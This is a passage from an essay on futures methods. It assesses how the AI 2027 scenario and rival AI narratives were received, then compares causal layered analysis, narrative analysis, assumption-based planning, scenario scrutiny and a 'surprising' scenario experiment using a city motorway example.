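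So far, neither side has been entirely right. Marcus wrongly expected research agents to remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years, but his objection that the story gives readers no sense of the odds still holds. The authors were too optimistic about several measures in 2025 and too cautious in 2026 about how soon AI would speed up research. By early December 2026, events had tested only the part of the scenario that the authors considered better grounded. The step that makes the story frightening, from automated research to superintelligence within about a year, does not come until 2027.

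### Whether the form persuaded anyone

A story's accuracy doesn't determine how many people it convinces, so its success with readers needs separate evidence. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched one interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a video summary. Rodriguez and Cox put the eventual readership in the millions, including US Vice President JD Vance, who had said he had read it. Lifland had put the chance of such a large response at only about 10 percent.

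These figures show that the scenario format attracted attention on a scale that abstract arguments for the same conclusion had rarely reached. They don't measure how many readers changed their minds. People already worried about AI were probably more likely to open the page, and a reader, even a vice president, may not accept the scenario. Lifland believes that many people came to take fast progress more seriously, and that newcomers to AI safety now have a clearer picture of the danger. He may be right, but he has no comparison group of similar people who read a plain report or nothing. One of the project's goals was to get readers to write alternative scenarios, and he was disappointed that so few wrote good ones.

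Later events also cannot show that readers were right to be persuaded. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, someone who believed the story in 2025 because of its portrayal of a troubled president will have held a true belief for a bad reason.

### Rival stories about AI

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI spreading through society over decades, as electricity did. The essay reflects a belief that institutions set the pace of change and that people can remain in control by ordinary means. In a debate with Kokotajlo on Bankless, Narayanan argued that adaptation is the slowest step, because business models, laws and norms have to change before a new ability has much effect. In the version on the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo replied that progress so far had been about as fast as he had predicted.

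Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" in 2024 about what could happen with AI if everything goes right. In his story, AI compresses 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He regards intelligence as an enormous force for good, though experiments, laws and human habits limit how fast it can work. He has expert knowledge of AI and also a commercial interest in the story, because Anthropic sells AI.

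The AI Futures Project published its own hopeful vision, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work to make it safe and share its power widely. The group still believes AI could improve itself explosively, but in this scenario rival governments can cooperate to prevent it. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo suggested that *AI 2027* might be what happens if people have no such plan and try to muddle through.

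In Dator's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor's story is closest to continued growth, and the others are transformations. A reader who trusts institutions to absorb new technology will probably find Narayanan and Kapoor's story more credible, and one who thinks intelligence drives history will prefer the others. The METR study offers limited help in deciding between them because it measured how fast models improved inside one company, and they could improve very fast there while hospitals, courts and schools took decades to change.

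## Methods for exposing hidden assumptions, and tests of them

People who share the worldview behind a story rarely notice the story's assumptions. Futurists, literary scholars and military planners have developed procedures for finding them. To compare these procedures, suppose a city's transport department opens its plan for 2050 with the familiar claim "Traffic will keep growing, so the city needs another motorway."

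### Causal layered analysis

Causal layered analysis is Sohail Inayatullah's method of reading a claim about the future at four levels, from headline to underlying myth. Inayatullah, in *Poststructuralism as method*, reasons that the way people frame a problem affects which solutions they see and whom they expect to act. Each level therefore has its own problem, solution and problem-solver. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Causal layered analysis*, a set of instructions for groups, suggests drawing an iceberg and writing the visible events at the top. The group then works downwards:

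1. Headline (Inayatullah's "litany"): write the claim as a newspaper would report it. The department forecasts that traffic will grow by 2 percent a year and asks the government for a motorway. At this level, people usually expect a government or company to solve the problem.
2. Systemic causes: list the economic, social, political and historical reasons for the trend. The city may have approved housing far from jobs, cut bus routes and let employers offer free parking. It could reverse these decisions in partnership with employers and bus companies. Experts often dispute the data at this level, but seldom the framing of the problem.
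3. Worldview: ask what people have to believe for the trend to seem natural and the solution sensible. They may believe that a richer city always travels more, that a road's value is the time it saves drivers, and that governments exist to meet demand. It helps to describe the issue as a doctor, a religious community or a parent without a car might see it.
4. Myth or metaphor: look for the image that makes the worldview feel right. Road planners talk about flow and bottlenecks, as if traffic were a river that will flood unless somebody widens its bed.

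The group then builds an alternative from the bottom up. Suppose it compares traffic to a gas instead of a river, because a gas expands to fill whatever space it has. In the matching worldview, the amount of traffic depends partly on how much space the city gives to cars, and reaching a doctor matters more than driving fast. The systemic changes might be clinics and schools closer to homes, and a charge for using busy roads. The new headline could be "By 2050, nine in ten residents will reach a doctor within 15 minutes without a car." This plan measures success differently, and the traffic forecast is no longer a reason to build anything.

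Inayatullah considers the return to the headline essential because a group that stays at the lower levels may improve its categories without arriving at wiser policies. *CLA 2.0* (Inayatullah and Milojević, 2015) likewise presents the method as a way to reconstruct futures as well as take them apart. FoAM's *Causal layered analysis* adds that a group can look for alternatives within a single level. For example, it might keep the idea of the river but propose a toll instead of a wider road.

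Comparing traffic to a gas is not better than comparing it to a river just because the gas metaphor is newer. Which one fits better is partly a question of fact, and the city could investigate it by counting vehicles before and after it opened earlier roads. Causal layered analysis can prompt someone to ask for those counts but cannot replace them.

Inayatullah describes a real workshop on Bangkok's traffic, held in Thailand in 1993. At the headline level, participants proposed hiring transport consultants. At the systemic level, they blamed a shortage of roads and proposed building more, and getting mobile phones in the meantime. At the worldview level, they blamed a model of industrial growth, rooted in colonialism, that treated the big city as superior to the countryside. They wanted to decentralise the economy so that people would not feel they had to leave their way of life. The participants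 treated road-building as a systemic solution, whereas the imaginary department's motorway is already in the headline, but Inayatullah thinks arguing about what belongs at which level defeats the purpose.

The method worked less well when participants had too much at stake to question the headline. At an Australian university in 1994, staff discussing falling enrolments moved from asking for more scholarships to asking whether a university was a prison or a garden of knowledge. But Inayatullah called a later workshop there, with senior managers about a cut in government funding, the "most difficult and least satisfying" of all his analyses. The managers could hardly get beyond the language of administration and money because, he writes, everyone's job depended on it. Engineers who build motorways for a living might have the same difficulty. Inayatullah also warns that a group can spend so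 long questioning a problem that it never designs a policy.

### Narrative analysis

Cowart (2022) connects causal layered analysis with the study of plot. He suggests placing the headline and systemic claims along the stages of a hero's journey to find the story underneath them. In the department's story, gridlock is the threat that sends the hero on the journey, and the motorway is the prize.

Raven and Elahi (2015), in *The New Narrative*, provide more general tools. They distinguish a narrative from its plot, which is the sequence of events, and from the world in which the events happen. Every narrative is partial, because its narrator leaves things out and has opinions. Raven and Elahi wrote mainly for people who produce scenarios, but readers can use the same distinctions to question a narrative.

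The claim about the motorway has no stated narrator, no "I" or "we", so it reads like a fact. But the transport department, which builds roads, chose that sentence. Raven and Elahi make a similar point about a set of Shell scenarios in which most of the named characters are institutions. The apparently neutral text is still Shell's account of what other institutions will do.

An analyst can ask who acts in the sentence. Traffic grows and the city needs something, but nobody chooses to drive, approves a housing estate or loses a home to the motorway. The claim is much easier to disagree with when the analyst rewrites it with people in it: "We expect more residents to drive, because we plan to approve homes where no bus runs, and we want to build them a motorway."

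Asking where a story starts and ends can expose its assumptions. The motorway story starts with traffic already growing and ends with a new motorway. If it started 20 years earlier, when the city closed a suburban railway, the growth would look like the result of a decision. If it continued for 15 years after the opening, readers would find out whether the motorway had filled up.

The biggest gap in the forecast is that nobody explains why traffic should keep growing until 2050. In *Futures Literacy through Narrative*, Liveley, Slocombe and Spiers offer a reason why readers may not notice this. People assume that an imagined world resembles their own until the author tells them otherwise, which literary theorists call the principle of minimal departure. (Lauer and colleagues followed a similar rule when they scored unstated features of a scenario as unchanged.) Readers will therefore assume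 that the five-day week, the office and the school run continue. An analyst can list these assumptions and ask which of them the forecast depends on.

Liveley and colleagues also discuss a list of fallacies that the critic Gary Westfahl found in failed science fiction predictions. One is extrapolation, the belief that a trend will continue in the same way indefinitely, and the department's sentence fits this description well. An opponent who says driverless cars are bound to solve the problem may commit another, the belief that people always adopt a new technology. These labels help identify assumptions, but a prediction that fits one may still be right, since some trends do continue for decades.

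Liveley and colleagues find more value in science fiction's attention to consequences. They cite the writer Frederik Pohl, who thought science fiction should foresee traffic jams rather than cars. For the motorway, this would mean predicting the housing estates developers will build around its junctions. Raven and Elahi similarly distinguish stories that focus on a technology in a barely described world from stories in which the world determines what the technology does. The department describes its motorway in detail but says almost nothing else about 2050.

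Raven and Elahi think the tense of a scenario matters too. They suggest that politicians and advertisers use the future tense so often that it now makes audiences sceptical, while the past tense implies that somebody survived to tell the tale. They offer this as literary theory rather than an experimental result. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving similar groups the same scenario in different tenses and asking how credible they find it.

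Liveley and colleagues also run workshops in futures literacy, which they define as "the capacity to think about the future". Each participant invents a character, and the group then talks in character to work out a world these people could share at a future date. A facilitator asks the characters about their values and beliefs. In a workshop on the motorway, one participant might play a home nurse with six patients to visit, and another a lorry driver whose lorry now drives itself. Both are part of "traffic", but they may want different things from the city.

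### Assumption-based planning

According to RAND's *Assumption Based Planning*, the think tank developed this method mainly to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends applying it to a plan that already exists. It has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan.
2. Find those that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan's success rests on them, and "vulnerable", meaning future events could overturn them.
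3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that warn of a failing assumption.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge.

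A first list for the motorway might look like this.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic grows by 2 percent a year | Yes | Yes, if more people work at home or fewer move to the city |
| The motorway does not attract many new journeys | Yes | Yes, if developers build along it |
| Interest rates stay low during construction | Yes | Yes |
| Builders can obtain concrete | Yes | Hardly |
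| Most cars are electric by 2050 | No | Yes |

Arithmetic can show how much a conclusion depends on an assumption. If existing roads can carry 30 percent more traffic and traffic grows 2 percent a year, the roads will be full in about 13 years, because 1.02¹³ is roughly 1.3. At 1 percent growth, it will take about 26 years. Halving the growth rate removes most of the urgency, so the case for expanding the roads soon depends heavily on the assumed rate.

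A signpost that this assumption is failing could be three years in a row with traffic growth below 1 percent. As a hedge, the city could buy the land now but build the motorway in stages, with bridges strong enough to carry a railway instead. As a shaping action, the city could make traffic grow as forecast by approving more housing that people can reach only by car, but this would protect the plan by making the original problem worse. Planners therefore need to ask whether they want an assumption to hold before they act to make it hold.

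Assumptions that nobody has written down are harder to find. Dewar suggests showing outsiders a list of the known assumptions with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add obvious ones the planners missed. He also warns that organisations forget the assumptions behind plans that worked, and that a new plan can bring in new assumptions. For example, a city may have no reason to worry about interest rates until it decides to borrow money for a motorway.

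Planners can also write scenarios in which a load-bearing assumption fails, so the scenarios are sure to be relevant to their plan. Listing things that could go wrong will probably not reveal the belief that a road's main purpose is to save drivers time, because no future event would prove that belief false. A group using causal layered analysis is more likely to question the belief, but less likely to identify a number to monitor.

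### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, recommends testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would unfold. It argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test, because anyone who tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world runs into difficulties. The writer can then use the difficulties to improve the proposal.

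The procedure is just as useful for the alternative to the motorway. "Charge drivers at busy times and spend the money on buses and local clinics" sounds complete. With dates added, the plan might go like this. In 2028 the council approves the charge by two votes. In 2029 drivers start paying, but the new buses have not arrived because the city is buying them with money from the charge. Residents of the outer estates have to pay and still have no other way to get to work. In 2030 they vote out their councillors, and the new majority abolishes the charge. The writer can now see that the buses have to come first, so the city must borrow to buy them.

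In the comments on an AI Futures Project blog post, a defender of the method explains one of its checks. It counts against a plan if the plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest, though the planner may have good reason to expect such behaviour. Another commenter objects that every detailed scenario contains unstated assumptions about who has authority to decide and who can overrule them. In the traffic story, the writer assumes that a city can charge drivers on roads that may belong to the national government. The writer should state this assumption and check the law.

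A story in which a plan fails can reveal a weakness, such as the late buses, but it does not show that failure is likely, for the reasons Tversky and Kahneman gave. A success story has its own risk, since imagining an outcome can make people more confident that it will happen. It would be sensible for someone other than the plan's author to write at least one of the stories.

Governments also test policies against scenarios that others have already written. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), contains five scenarios based on six critical uncertainties. It leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can add their own. Ready-made scenarios let officials compare many policies under the same conditions, but they are less likely to expose a problem specific to one policy, such as the order in which a city buys buses and charges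 drivers.

### An experiment with the word "surprising"

Derbyshire and his colleagues tested a much smaller intervention, a one-word change to a standard scenario exercise. In the intuitive logics method, planners draw diagrams of causes and then choose two outcomes that are extreme but "still plausible". The researchers suspected that "plausible" keeps people close to what they already know, and that asking for "surprising" outcomes would broaden their thinking.

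The researchers recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through a website and paid them £3 each. After brief training, participants studied diagrams of what drives Covid deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They also saw the figures for August 2021, 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the house price in August 2022. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values, and which topic came with a simple diagram and which with a complex one. The table shows the average gap between high and low values.

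| Topic | Diagram | "Probable" | "Plausible" | "Surprising" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths | Simple | 5,123 | 4,032 | 39,935 |
| Covid deaths | Complex | 5,172 | 10,739 | 10,120 |
| House price | Simple | £66,413 | £100,123 | £174,251 |
| House price | Complex | £85,378 | £82,857 | £212,619 |

For house prices, the word "surprising" produced a range about twice as wide as "plausible" did, with both kinds of diagram. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001).

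The result for Covid is much weaker. With the simple diagram, the "surprising" range was ten times as wide as the "plausible" one, but with the complex diagram it was slightly narrower. The average of 39,935 had a standard deviation of 124,269, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of it. The reported p-value for "surprising" against "plausible" is 0.03, but the test appears to count only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

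Derbyshire and his colleagues also conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" much alike, but the evidence is mixed. The two words produced similar ranges for Covid, but for house prices the "plausible" range was wider overall, by a margin that passed the researchers' own test. In a questionnaire at the end, people in the "surprising" group did not distinguish descriptions of the probable from descriptions of the plausible, while people in the other two groups largely did.

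Wider ranges are not necessarily better, because participants who give a more extreme number when asked for a surprising one may just be following instructions. The researchers measured the width of the ranges, not whether they contained the eventual figures or whether anyone discovered a hidden assumption. They also acknowledge that people working alone online for 20 minutes are very different from experts in a workshop lasting several days.

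The transport department could still use the idea, because it takes almost no effort. Planners who consider growth of 20 to 60 percent plausible might name a fall of 40 percent as a surprising low. They would then have to explain what could cause it, which might reveal what their forecast depends on. The experiment did not test whether this happens.

### Evidence from the people who use the methods

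Causal layered analysis is popular. Tang's *Myth in CLA* cites a review of 292 academic papers on it from 2000 to 2022. However, Inayatullah's case for its usefulness consists largely of his own accounts of workshops he took part in. They show that groups can move from discussing traffic jams to discussing colonialism in one session. Because he told the participants to look for a worldview, finding one mainly shows that they followed the procedure. He does not compare them with groups who spent the same time discussing the problem in their own way.

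Liveley and colleagues quote one participant in their futures literacy workshops who came to see the future as "something I have the power to impact". This self-reported feeling does not show that the participant became better at noticing assumptions or later acted differently. Liveley and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis that such storytelling can change how people think and behave.

Dewar admits it is hard to measure how many surprises assumption-based planning has prevented, and offers cases from his own practice instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume endless economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market declined before this work was finished, and Dewar writes that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. In 1987 his team noticed that a proposed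 military doctrine relied on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address this, but the United States kept its lead, so the change was never tested.

Both cases suggest that outsiders can find assumptions that planners have missed, but they do not show that outsiders need this method to do it. Consultants also have more reason to publish successes than failures. Dewar, who is unusually frank about such problems, recalls a 1995 symposium on planning methods, sponsored by the US Air Force, where his was the only presentation to discuss a method's weaknesses.

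A fairer test could use old plans that failed because of a known assumption. Researchers would disguise the names and dates in the plans, then give the plans to teams of planners. Some teams would use causal layered analysis, some assumption-based planning, and some only unaided discussion of the same length. The researchers would then count how many teams using each method found the failed assumption, and how many false alarms each method produced. Such a study would need many people and a lot of time. Derbyshire and his colleagues estimate that a full scenario exercise with proper comparison groups would take several hundred motivated, knowledgeable people and several days.

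### When analysts find different myths

An analyst trying to identify someone else's worldview may read their own into the evidence. A critic of capitalism will probably blame traffic on capitalism, and an engineer may blame bad engineering. Explanations of Bangkok's traffic show how much interpretations can differ. The 1993 workshop traced the congestion to a belief in the superiority of the big city. Marks, in *An urban political ecology of Bangkok's awful traffic congestion*, draws on research from 2018 and emphasises power relations and the city's unplanned, uneven development. Both explanations could be right, but the workshop's suggests developing the countryside, while Marks's could suggest sharing roads and transport more fairly within Bangkok.

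One reply is that analysts should examine themselves too. Inayatullah (2005), in *Causal Layered Analysis*, writes that looking for the cultural basis of a question "turns the analytic gaze on the questioner herself", so that she has to ask why she is asking it. He has also acknowledged that his method belongs to its own worldview, which favours combining many approaches. But people examining their own beliefs still rely on those beliefs to do it, so it would be safer for the transport department and a residents' group to analyse the motorway separately and then exchange results.

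Inayatullah's other reply is that answers in causal layered analysis are "neither right nor wrong", because the aim is a dialogue between different ways of knowing. This is a good defence of the method as a source of ideas, since two analysts who find different myths give the city two starting points for an alternative. But if no answer can be wrong, an analyst who finds a river metaphor beneath the forecast has not discovered anything about the planners. To claim a discovery, the analyst would have to test the interpretation, for instance by comparing how often planners use words like "flow" in cities that built motorways and in cities that decided against them.

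Tang also questions whether the images analysts find guide anybody. Many published examples, such as a police department as "a toothless tiger", seem to him only to describe a predicament. He also found that the word "myth" translates badly into Chinese, where the usual terms mean either stories about gods or confused thinking. He asked five Taiwanese friends whether a list of myths that Inayatullah had identified, including "Doctor knows best", were *shénhuà*, or stories about gods. Four saw no connection, and the fifth accepted the term only in its Western sense. Tang therefore proposes separating "core beliefs" from "heroic myths". The sample was tiny, and the exercise tested a translation rather than agreement between analysts. Researchers could measure that agreement by having several analysts interpret the same scenario independently and calculating a kappa, as they could for Dator's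 four futures.

Disagreement is less of a problem in assumption-based planning, because planners can combine their lists of assumptions. The overlap between lists can also suggest how many assumptions everyone has missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 assumptions in the motorway plan and another finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 25. The second analyst found half of the first one's assumptions. If that analyst also found about half of all the assumptions, the total is about 15 / 0.5 = 30, and about five are still missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation works only if the analysts search independently and every assumption is equally easy to find. If both analysts drive to work, for example, they will tend to overlook the same things, and the number missing will probably be higher than five.
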